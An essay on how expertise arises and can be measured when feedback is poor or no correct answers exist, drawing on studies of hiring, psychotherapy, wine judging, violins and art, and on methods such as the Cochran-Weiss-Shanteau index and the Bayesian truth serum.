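Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where luck can affect feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, for example because some results are missing or because the judge's own actions changed the results. Poker is therefore kind, even though it involves a lot of luck, and playing more hands reduces the effect of that luck. More experience in a wicked environment may only make people more confident in a mistake.

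Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, and his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. His record would have misled an outsider too, so a visible result is a good outside check only if the expert didn't cause it.

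### Results that the judge never sees

A manager can get clear feedback on hiring for years and learn nothing about his own judgment, because he usually never finds out how the applicants he rejected would have done. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises this argument, which they had published in 1978.

Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants would succeed, and a manager picks 20 of them at random. About 14 of the 20 succeed. The manager sees a 70% success rate and may conclude that he is a good judge of people. He never learns that about 56 of the 80 applicants he rejected would also have succeeded. The table compares him with two other managers who choose from the same applicants.

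| Manager | Hires who succeed | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 17 of 20 (85%) | 53 of 80 (66%) |
| Picks at random | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Worse than random | 12 of 20 (60%) | 58 of 80 (73%) |

To judge their own skill, hiring managers would have to compare how the people they hired performed with how the people they rejected would have performed, but they see only the first. A manager can be right about most of the people he hires even when he would have done better to choose from those he rejected.

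What happens after the choice can make outcomes an even poorer guide to skill. If the company gives new staff good mentors, who rescue three of the random manager's six failures, his hit rate rises to 85%, the same as the skilled manager's. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The better service can itself bring better tips, so his predictions appear correct whether or not he has any skill. He could test himself by giving some of these customers poor service and some of the others good service, but if his predictions are good, the test will cost him money.

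### Which professions produce experts

In a review of earlier research, Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that whether experts perform well depends heavily on the task. Kahneman and Klein report his lists:

| How the experts performed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
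| Badly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks and badly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The professions on the first list tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. They also tend to deal with things that don't change while being examined, such as soil samples. A patient's mood, however, may change during an interview, partly because of the psychologist. Because these features tend to occur together, the lists can't show how much each matters.

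The two groups may also have faced different tests. Shanteau notes that decision researchers had mainly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while researchers who studied how experts think had concentrated on fields such as physics. Decision researchers often compare professionals with a statistical formula, which is a harder test than comparing them with beginners. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, and found that the formula was more accurate in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. A clinician who is less accurate than a formula may still judge better than a novice, so the second list doesn't show that these professions have no skill.

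Professionals may be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which matters for anyone choosing an adviser. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal, and that both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

### Whether psychotherapists improve with experience

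Therapists may see hundreds of patients, but the results can be hard to interpret. A patient who feels better might have recovered without therapy, and one who stops coming may be well or disappointed. In 1995 Stein and Lambert reviewed the research and found that more experienced therapists had modestly better results and fewer dropouts. Later comparisons have generally found that more experienced therapists don't get better results. But most of this research compared different groups of therapists, which may have differed in more than experience.

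Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), followed 170 therapists over time, using 18 years of records on 6,591 patients from the counselling centre of a large American university. The average therapist had 4.7 years of records. Before each session, patients answered 45 questions about their distress, relationships and daily life, and the researchers compared each patient's first and last scores.

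Patients improved about as much as patients in clinical trials do. But as therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less on average. This was true whether the researchers measured experience in years or in patients seen, even after they allowed for how distressed patients were at the start. Some therapists did get better.

Therapists also lost fewer patients after only one or two sessions as they became more experienced. The main analysis left out patients who attended fewer than three sessions, so experienced therapists may have kept some difficult patients who would once have left without being counted. This could hide a small gain in skill. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study in Germany and largely found no link between experience and results. The evidence that therapists don't improve with experience is therefore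 stronger than the evidence that they get worse.

Therapists can improve by the standards of their training without getting better results. Hill and colleagues followed 23 trainees and found that they used helping skills better and formed better working relationships with patients, but their patients' symptoms did not improve more than before. The group was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

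The 170 therapists could look at their patients' scores throughout, a kind of feedback most therapists lack, and the centre let them use the scores as they saw fit. A score can show that a patient is getting worse, but not what the therapist did wrong or how another approach would have worked. In a second study from 2016, by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and others, therapists worked with a clearer system of feedback and did seem to improve with experience. This is encouraging, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

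Extra study has not been a reliable substitute for feedback on outcomes. In 2015, Chow and colleagues linked deliberate practice by psychotherapists to better results. But in 2022, Janse and colleagues found that the time therapists said they spent on learning activities did not predict how their clients did, according to *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

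### Whether the conditions apply to ethics

Some moral advice includes a prediction. The neighbour who told the shopkeeper to apologise expected his brother to forgive him. Like the hiring manager, she gets incomplete feedback, because she never sees how other advice would have turned out. She also can't learn from it whether the shopkeeper owed his brother the money.

The two conditions neither rule out skill in answering that question nor give reason to expect it, because the question isn't about a later event. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. They warn against relying on the quality of someone's reasoning instead, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without ever making a good prediction. The warning is sound, but the definition can't settle whether ethics has experts, because it would exclude anyone whose judgments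 nobody could score, however good they were.

Mathematicians are the best evidence that skill can develop without feedback from later events. Shanteau lists them among the successful experts, although they learn from gaps in their proofs rather than from events. People can also check the answer to a word puzzle without waiting for later events. Few people can quickly think of one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.

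Moral philosophers get some feedback like this. When a colleague describes a counterexample to a philosopher's principle, she may see at once that the principle fails. Colleagues can also show her that an argument is invalid, but nobody can show her that her verdict on a hard case is wrong. This could help explain why philosophers do well on tests of reasoning but change their verdicts on the boxcar cases when the order of the cases changes.

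Immediate recognition is not proof, however. Chess players can be wrong to admire a move, but they will find out as the game continues. The word puzzle has no further check, because "sky" is right only in the sense that English speakers connect it with the other three words. When everyone agrees about a moral case, they may be seeing something true, as good chess players usually do, or they may only share a habit of thought. People who think ten cents is obviously right can find their mistake by doing the sum, but slaveholders who thought slavery was obviously acceptable had no comparable check.

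Hard moral cases are also often unusual. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said he was wary of experts' intuition except about things they had dealt with often, while Klein was more willing to listen to it. An ethics committee may see many disputes about consent but only one patient like the man with dementia. By Kahneman's standard, its members should put little weight on their first reaction to his case.

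### Whether the conditions apply to taste

A student of wine or painting can get plenty of quick, clear feedback, but on questions of quality much of it is the teacher's opinion. The student learns to match the teacher's verdicts but is later supposed to judge how good the work is. If the teacher judges well, the verdicts match the quality of the work, and the learning environment is kind in Hogarth's sense. But the student also learns any prejudice the teacher has, and each lesson seems to confirm it.

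People can learn from feedback that others collected. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of earlier cases, and that people avoid poisonous mushrooms because others once ate them. A critic could similarly inherit good judgment from a tradition. But people learned about the mushrooms because someone saw the eater fall ill. The nearest equivalent in the arts is Hume's test of time, in which readers' lasting pleasure corrects critics' mistakes.

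Experts' opinions of one another are a poor substitute for results of this kind. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts' rankings of one another were consistent but poorly predicted who did well. The researchers could discover this only because they could score the answers.

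## Whether judges of wine and art agree with themselves and each other

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still test whether a judge gives the same answer twice. For example, they can pour a wine judge two glasses from one bottle without saying so and compare the scores. This measures reliability, which is how closely one judge's repeated judgments of the same thing match. Consensus is how closely different judges' independent judgments match. If wines differ in quality, a judge who gives a wine a gold medal on one tasting and no medal on another must be wrong at least once. Two judges who disagree, however, may value different things.

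A blind test can measure preference as well as detection and quality. Preference is what a person enjoys, so nobody can be wrong about their own. Most experiments with professional judges concern quality.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owns a winery in California. He wondered why wines such as his won gold at some competitions and did badly at others. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were.

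In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges gave the identical samples scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave them scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so a gold medal is less dependable than a rejection.

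Hodgson and Cao (2014), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, proposed an entrance test that judges pass by giving similar scores to identical wines, and calculated how likely someone was to pass by luck. When they applied the test to a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had worked in the wine trade for years, so long experience did not guarantee good performance, as was also true of psychotherapists.

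An Australian study looks more favourable. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, used scores collected over 15 years from 571 people on an advanced tasting course, three-quarters of them winemakers. The tasters scored wines out of 20 for overall quality. They knew they were being assessed, but not which wines appeared twice. About two-thirds showed statistically significant reliability with red wines, and half did with whites.

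The two studies set different standards. Gawel and Godden called a taster reliable if the wines that scored high the first time also tended to score high the second time. Someone who gave three wines 14, 16 and 18 and later gave them 16, 18 and 20 would count as perfectly reliable, although a competition might award the wines different medals each time. The match between two sets of scores can also be statistically significant but weak, because significance means only that the match was unlikely to be luck. But most of the tasters also did well on the study's other measures. They repeated their scores fairly closely and still gave different wines clearly different scores.

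The gap between reds and whites suggests one way a taster could be consistent without a fine palate. Gawel and Godden think the tasters may have used the depth of a red wine's colour as a sign of quality. This is a reasonable method, because colour tends to go with flavour, but a taster who relied on it alone would give two glasses from the same bottle similar scores even without tasting them.

Bodington (2023), in *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating*, reports that when judges rate the same wine more than once in a flight, their ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3 steps on a ten-step scale. The scale runs from no award through three grades each of bronze, silver and gold. If the ratings follow a bell curve, two ratings of the same wine will differ by three or more steps, the difference between a bronze and a silver, about 18% of the time.

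Judges in wine competitions usually rate each wine only once. Bodington's model treats that rating as a single draw from a range of ratings the judge might have given, and assumes as little as possible about that range. At a tasting in Stellenbosch, for example, one judge gave three glasses of the same Pinotage 70, 75 and 80 points. The 70 alone would have understated the judge's average rating of 75. Bodington stresses that such ratings are uncertain but not merely random.

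### Gold at one competition, nothing at the next

Hodgson also compared competitions with one another. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson 2009) covers more than 4,000 wines, of which 2,440 were entered in more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold-medal wines received no award at another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another.

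Chance alone could produce a figure like 47%. If each competition gave gold medals to a random tenth of its entries, a wine entered in six competitions would have a 47% chance of winning at least one. A producer who enters enough competitions can therefore expect a medal to put on the label, whatever the wine is like.

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analysed the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines at one competition. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation with those of the other judges on their panel, but about 10% of judges gave ratings that he could not distinguish from random ones. In a 2023 article, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, Bodington found that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

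Some of that agreement may not come from tasting. The fair's forms list each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar content, and colleagues who share beliefs about sweet wines could agree on that basis. The test may also be unfair to the odd 10%, because a judge with steady but very unusual taste would look random when compared only with other people.

Different competitions also have different judges, who may be looking for different things. Producers tend to enter wines they think are good, which makes agreement harder because small differences matter more when the wines are similar. If organisers added a few spoiled wines to every competition, the judges would agree much more, even though their skill hadn't changed.

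In 2012, Robert Ashton compared wine judges with professionals in other fields. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which collects findings on judged competitions, quotes his conclusion that both reliability (agreement with oneself) and consensus (agreement with others) are on average substantially lower in wine judging. He found little support for treating experienced wine judges as experts. The low reliability is more damaging than the low consensus, because a critic can defend disagreeing with a colleague more easily than disagreeing with himself.

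The same collection includes a 2010 study of men's gymnastics by Leskošek, Čuk and Karácsony, who found very high reliability among judges. Gymnastics judges work from written rules that set the deduction for each fault. Despite this reliability, the researchers also found frequent systematic bias in the scores of individual judges and whole panels.

Famous wine critics agree with one another more than competition judges do. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) reports average correlations between experts of 0.2 to 0.5 in earlier blind tastings, and higher agreement among the renowned critics it studied. These critics may agree more because they are better tasters, or because they have learned the same idea of what a good wine is. They also knew who produced the young wines they rated, so a château's reputation could have made their scores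 more similar.

Averaging scores can give a consistent result even when individual tasters are inconsistent or disagree with each other. In the Australian study, combining the scores of three tasters made the results for red wines more consistent, though the benefit was less clear for whites. *TasteBench* (2026) provides an extreme example, using ratings of food products by 627 untrained tasters. Individual tasters barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.077 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the panel's average ranking had a reliability of 0.825 when the researchers compared one half of the panel with the other.

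A small shared tendency is enough to make the average ratings of two groups agree closely. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of only 0.08, the average ratings of two separate groups of 50 will have a correlation of about 0.81, because individual quirks cancel out. The average is useful to a food company because it shows what such people tend to like, but it doesn't show that any of them is a good judge. Averaging also wouldn't remove a prejudice they all shared.

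### Whether competitions are too harsh a test

Defenders of wine judges can reply that nobody tastes well under competition conditions. A judge may have to rate dozens of wines in a row, which tires the palate. Bodington lists many other influences that remain when the label is hidden. A dry, acidic wine can seem refreshing after several sweet ones. People who know a lot about wine are more prone than others to favour wines at the beginning or end of a series. Background music affects professionals' ratings. Some judges have told Bodington that officials asked them to give more gold medals to keep producers happy.

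This is a fair defence of the judges but not of the medals, which are awarded under these same conditions. If it is right, people should agree more when they can take their time, and a group of friends in Princeton has tested something close to this for almost 40 years. *Tastings at Tea Time* (Malkiel, 2024) describes their 244 blind tastings of 1,708 wines. Each member gets eight glasses and about an hour, with bread, cheese and meat, and can go back to any glass before ranking all eight. The members are mostly retired economists and executives, and several own impressive cellars.

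Members of the group add up the ranks that each wine receives, so a wine that all eight members put first scores 8 and one that they all put last scores 64. If they ranked at random, every wine would score around 36, and Malkiel says that totals in the mid-30s are what they get when they disagree. Axios' *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (2025) reports that, with one notable exception, the group has found no dependable differences between the wines. The members didn't reach consensus even in a comfortable setting, but they are amateurs who usually compare wines of a similar type, and they talk and drink throughout. The tastings are also weak evidence about whether each member is consistent, since a member could have firm preferences that the others don't share.

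A stronger defence is that averages hide some excellent judges. About 10% of Hodgson's judges were consistent, and a competition could in principle hire only them. But Hodgson told the *Guardian* in 2013 that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next, which suggests that much of their consistency was luck. The Australian results are better evidence that some tasters are dependable, at least with red wine.

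### Naming the wine

The best-known blind tasting suggests that experts can also struggle to identify wines, which is a different skill from scoring them consistently. In Paris in 1976, French experts compared leading French wines with unknown ones from California and gave the Californians first place. Malkiel recounts that they also failed to tell which wines were which. One expert declared that a famous French wine was "definitely California. It has no nose." Another, the editor of a French wine magazine, asked for her score sheet back when she found out she had ranked American wines first.

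In 2012 the Princeton economists repeated the exercise with nine tasters and wines from New Jersey. The French judges preferred the New Jersey wines and again couldn't identify where the wines came from. Statistical analysis found no dependable ranking of the wines. Labels do matter to people who can see them. In an experiment by Ashton, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were Californian, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey.

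These failures are evidence against the judges' ability to detect a wine's origin when the task is hard, as it was here because growers had made the wines from similar grapes in a similar style. They don't show whether the judges were right about which wines were better. The Master of Wine exam also requires candidates to identify unlabelled wines, as well as assess their quality. In *How – and why – to blind taste*, the wine writer Sam Cole-Johnson describes failing the blind-tasting section of one stage for the second time, in 2024. Passing an exam that working professionals sometimes fail is better evidence of skill than holding a certificate that everyone gets.

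It is less clear that training produces the skill. Capehart (2019), in *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that trained tasters were only slightly more accurate than others. Even that small advantage could be because people with a good palate are more likely to sign up for training.

Wine training seems to go with different preferences. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) collected more than 6,000 tastings in which people didn't know the price. On average, people enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, but those with wine training showed no such tendency and may have enjoyed the expensive ones more. Price doesn't measure quality, so this can't settle who has better taste. But an untrained drinker who follows a trained one's advice may pay more for a wine they like less.

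### Old violins and new ones

Violinists have long believed that instruments by Antonio Stradivari and other old Italian makers sound better than modern ones. Claudia Fritz, an acoustics researcher, and colleagues tested this in *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012). In a hotel room in Indianapolis, 21 experienced violinists wore dark goggles and played three new violins and three old ones, two of them by Stradivari. Their favourite was a new violin, and their least favourite was a Stradivari. When the researchers asked 17 of the players whether the instrument they would most like to take home was old or new, three got it right, seven got it wrong, and seven said they couldn't tell.

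The first test took place in a hotel room, a poor place to judge a concert instrument, so the team repeated it with ten renowned soloists and twelve violins in a rehearsal room and a 300-seat hall. Six of the ten chose a new violin when asked which they would take on an imaginary tour in place of their own. The soloists could not tell old violins from new ones better than chance. In a third study, published in 2017, audiences in Paris and New York listened to three new violins and three by Stradivari. They generally preferred the new ones, whose sound also carried better in the hall.

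The trials tested detection, preference and one practical quality, how well a violin can be heard from the seats. The results are evidence against the consensus about old violins, which experts formed while knowing which violin they were hearing. The trials don't show that the players had poor judgment. The soloists had clear favourites, and one new violin was easily the most popular of the twelve. A player might also need months to get the best out of a Stradivari.

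### Abstract paintings by artists, children and animals

In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), Hawley-Dolan and Winner tested the claim that a child could have painted a famous abstract picture. They showed 32 art students and 40 psychology students pairs of similar-looking paintings, one by a recognised abstract artist and the other by a child, an ape, a monkey or an elephant. The students said which they liked more and which they thought was the better work. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had swapped labels, so that a chimpanzee's painting, for example, was labelled as an artist's.

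Both groups picked the professional's painting about two times in three, more often than chance, and still tended to pick it when the labels were wrong. This suggests that they were responding to something in the paintings themselves, since reputation would have led them to the other painting. They may have been noticing that someone had planned the picture, which is closer to detecting intention than to judging quality. A gifted child's painting could be better than a dull professional's and still look less deliberate.

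The study gives less support to the idea of expert judges. Art students liked the professionals' work more often than psychology students did, but they were no more likely to judge it the better work. A novice could take this as a reason to trust their own judgment on easy comparisons. The result doesn't show whether critics are better than novices at comparing one professional painter with another, which is what people usually want from critics.

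### Expert and lay readers of AI writing

In a 2025 blind test by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, people read 300 non-fiction articles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Those who often used AI for writing did very well, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. The researchers had given them no training or feedback, so they had apparently learned the skill by using the models. The AI articles came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and newer models' writing may be harder to spot.

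*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by AI models with passages by writers who had graduate training in creative writing. The passages were up to 450 words long and imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 28 expert readers and 131 lay readers judged the quality of the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them.

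When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number favours the human. Lay readers' opinions were mixed. The researchers then gave one model further training on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI's writing for quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87, and preferred it much more strongly for faithfulness to the author's style. Lay readers also shifted toward the AI's writing.

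The first result shows that the experts were responding to something that many lay readers missed or didn't mind, but the second makes it harder to say what. The extra training removed habits typical of AI writing, such as a high density of clichés, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this is why opinions reversed. The scores look the same whether an expert marks a passage down for its clichés, which is a judgment of quality, or because it sounds like a machine, which may only be detecting where it came from.

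## Scoring human judges when no correct answers are known

A wine competition that wants to keep only its best judges cannot check their scores against the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct scores. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways to rank judges without these known correct answers, called ground truth. The simplest is to check only how consistent each judge's answers are with one another.

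### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau suggested treating a judge as a measuring instrument. A working thermometer shows different readings in hot and cold water, and the same reading when someone dips it twice in the same water. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, print the resulting index as a ratio:

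CWS = Discrimination ÷ Inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers differ between items, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge sees the same item again. The C in CWS stands for the statistician William Cochran, who had independently proposed a similar ratio for another purpose.

Suppose two judges taste four wines twice each, without knowing about the repeats, and score them out of 20.

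| Judge | Wine A | Wine B | Wine C | Wine D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 11, 12 | 14, 13 | 15, 16 | 18, 17 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 26.7 |
| Carl | 10, 13 | 15, 12 | 14, 17 | 19, 16 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Both judges give the wines the same average scores, 11.5, 13.5, 15.5 and 17.5, with an overall average of 14.5. Discrimination is the sum of the squared distances between each wine's average and 14.5 (9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20), doubled because there were two tastings and divided by three, the number of wines minus one. Inconsistency is the sum of the squared distances between each of a judge's eight scores and that judge's average for the wine, divided by four, the number of scores minus the number of wines. Ruth's scores are always half a point from her average for the wine and Carl's are always a point and a half from his, so her ratio of discrimination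 to inconsistency is nine times his.

A steady judge can still have a low ratio. A judge who scored the four wines 15 and 15, 15 and 16, 15 and 15, and 16 and 15 would be steadier than Ruth, but his ratio would be only 0.7 because he hardly tells the wines apart.

### Where the index picked out experts

Weiss and colleagues cite several studies in which the index worked as it should. Professional ergonomists had higher ratios than ergonomics students and members of other professions when judging patients' risk of arm and shoulder disorders. In simulated air traffic control, ratios fell as researchers added more planes. Ratios also kept rising with training long after the number of accidents had stopped falling, so in this case the index was more sensitive than the accident count.

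Weiss and colleagues then tested the index on two tasks with known answers. They had 20 students do sums in their heads and 12 experienced golfers putt towards a target, and ranked each group by the index and by accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for the sums and 0.68 for the putts. The golf result is impressive because the calculation used only how far the ball rolled, not where the target was. But with so few people, the true correlations could be much lower or higher. A cruder method, ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer, did better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89.

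In the sums experiment, the index agreed much more closely (0.86) with a measure of whether a student's answers rose and fell with the correct ones. A student whose answers were always 20% too high would get a perfect score on that measure, and multiplying every answer by 1.2 doesn't change the index either.

The index failed to separate experts from novices in a study of flying. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The pilots distinguished most between scenarios and the geography students were the most consistent, but the three groups' ratios did not differ significantly. People may have remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. When the researchers added a task to interfere with memory, more experienced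 pilots tended to have higher ratios. They tried this version only on qualified pilots, so it is unclear whether it would distinguish pilots from geography students. Memory would be an even greater problem in ethics, because few people forget their judgments about cases such as a dying patient.

All these studies needed either correct answers or people already accepted as experts. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to assume the analyst can identify the true experts, but write that this "seems unavoidable in the early stages of research". In a field where only experts can recognise experts, an outsider could not identify any to begin with.

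### Why consistency does not establish accuracy

Suppose Ruth scores every wine by sweetness alone, and wine A is the driest and wine D the sweetest. Her ratio is still 26.7. If drier wines are better, she has ranked all four in reverse order, yet she still looks far more expert than Carl. Assigning her four pairs of scores to the wines in any of the 24 possible orders would give the same ratio, because the calculation doesn't depend on which wine deserved which score.

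Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who responds consistently to an irrelevant feature can earn a high ratio, and that choosing the right thing to measure takes knowledge of the field. Researchers studying air traffic control eventually settled on measuring the time planes took to pass through a sector. A competition organiser who suspected Ruth of judging by sweetness could compare her scores with the wines' sugar content, but would then have to decide how much sweetness should count.

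Consistency is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it. Suppose a judge answers the same yes-or-no questions twice, and each question has a right answer. If she changes her answer to 30% of them, one of her two answers to each of those must be wrong, so at most 85% of all her answers can be right. If she never changes an answer, she could be right about all the questions or none of them. An organiser can therefore use a consistency test to rule out bad judges, but not to show that those who pass are good.

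People often repeat the same mistakes, even in tasks with an outside check. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged the same pairs of bumblebees three times. They gave the same right answer all three times on 42% of decisions and the same wrong answer all three times on 27%, so nearly four in ten of their consistent answers were wrong. Experts were more consistent than the two groups of non-experts, but they were not reliably more likely to be right all three times.

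More encouraging results come from research on superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in large tournaments for predicting political events. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call consistency and discrimination "silver standards" for when correct answers are unavailable. They asked people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible", and to solve problems in logic and probability. Superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on every kind of test. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in another, although the separate skills were only weakly related to one another.

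This shows that people known to be accurate also tend to be consistent. An organiser choosing moral advisers would need the reverse to be true, that consistent people tend to be accurate. That may hold among forecasters, because events have repeatedly corrected them. But a moral adviser may have consistently applied the wrong standard for forty years, with nothing to correct it.

### Inferring expertise from agreement

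Another approach compares judges with one another. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 students to put lists in order, such as countries by land area or American presidents by date. Their statistical model assumes that the items have true positions along a line and that everyone judges those positions with some error, which is larger for some people than for others. The model estimates both the shared order and the size of each person's error from the rankings alone, and the people with the least error count as the experts.

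On six general-knowledge tasks, the method's estimates of students' expertise correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.56 to 0.95. The students' own ratings of their knowledge beforehand correlated with accuracy at 0.28 at most, and their confidence afterwards at 0.61 at most. The method can also rank forecasters before the outcome is known. Its estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.72 for predictions of the final order of American football teams, and at 0.40 for predictions of the order in which contestants would leave a television show.

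Agreement is informative here because the students were all aiming at the same answer and mostly made unrelated mistakes. Lee and colleagues say their method is unlikely to work if most people's knowledge is fundamentally wrong. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 tasters judge wines by a rule that gives the right answer to 60% of yes-or-no questions, and each of them misapplies it 10% of the time. The other 20 tasters are always right. The majority verdict will almost always follow the rule, so a taster who uses the rule will agree with the majority on about 90% of questions, despite being right on only 58%. The 20 perfect tasters will each agree with the majority on only 60%, so ranking the tasters by agreement would put the best ones at the bottom.

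A more elaborate model could detect that the 20 agree closely among themselves and treat the panel as two camps. Lee and colleagues suggest an extension like this for cases where different groups have different justifiable beliefs. Such a model still would not show which camp was right, because a small sect can agree as closely as a small group of experts.

The method also ranks people only against one another. In a room full of pretenders, it would still put someone first.

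### Paying people for honest answers

Judges may also hide what they think, perhaps to please wine producers. Economists have designed payments that make honest reporting the most profitable choice even when nobody can check the answer. Peer prediction, the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose half of all wines are good, and tasters like a good wine 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A taster who likes a wine should then think the next taster has a 68% chance of liking it, or a 32% chance if she dislikes it herself. The organiser turns her report into the matching forecast and pays her more the closer it comes to what the next taster says. If she lies, the organiser will use a forecast she doesn't believe, so she can expect to earn less.

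The organiser has to know all these probabilities in advance, and the tasters must not collude. Under a standard rule that pays one minus the squared error of the forecast, honest tasters would earn 0.78 on average, while tasters who agreed to report liking every wine would earn 0.90. The payments also would not expose an error that the tasters honestly shared. If sweetness makes them all like a wine, they predict one another well and the organiser pays them well.

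Dražen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. The organiser no longer needs to know the probabilities, because people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = log (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose a survey asks whether people prefer red or white wine. On average, respondents predict that 25% will say white, but 40% do. Everyone who said white scores the natural logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or 0.47, and everyone who said red scores the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 75, or −0.22. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

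People expect to score best by answering honestly because they treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. A woman who prefers white wine will usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than red drinkers will, so she expects the group as a whole to underestimate it and "white" to score better than "red". A man who prefers red expects the opposite, so he also expects to do best by telling the truth, though only one of them will turn out to be right. *Collective Revelation* points out that this depends on two strong assumptions. People's preferences must be like independent tosses of a weighted coin, and everyone must have the same knowledge of the weighting.

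The Bayesian truth serum seems to encourage honesty. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, but a third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores led to more truthful answers.

An honest answer can still be false. If everyone in a room sincerely believes in astrology and predicts that everyone else does too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so each person scores zero for the answer, just as they would if astrology were true. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, current projects apply the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, where other evidence can eventually show who was right. They also apply it to artistic judgments, where such evidence is harder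 to find.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) later used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. They propose choosing the answer that more people give than the group predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes. These people expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no, who probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" answers, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

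The researchers explain the rule with two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. Everyone knows both percentages but not which world is real. If the two worlds seem equally likely at first, someone who leans towards yes should predict that 78% will vote yes, and someone who leans towards no should predict 66%. The average prediction is 73%. Only 60% actually vote yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it.

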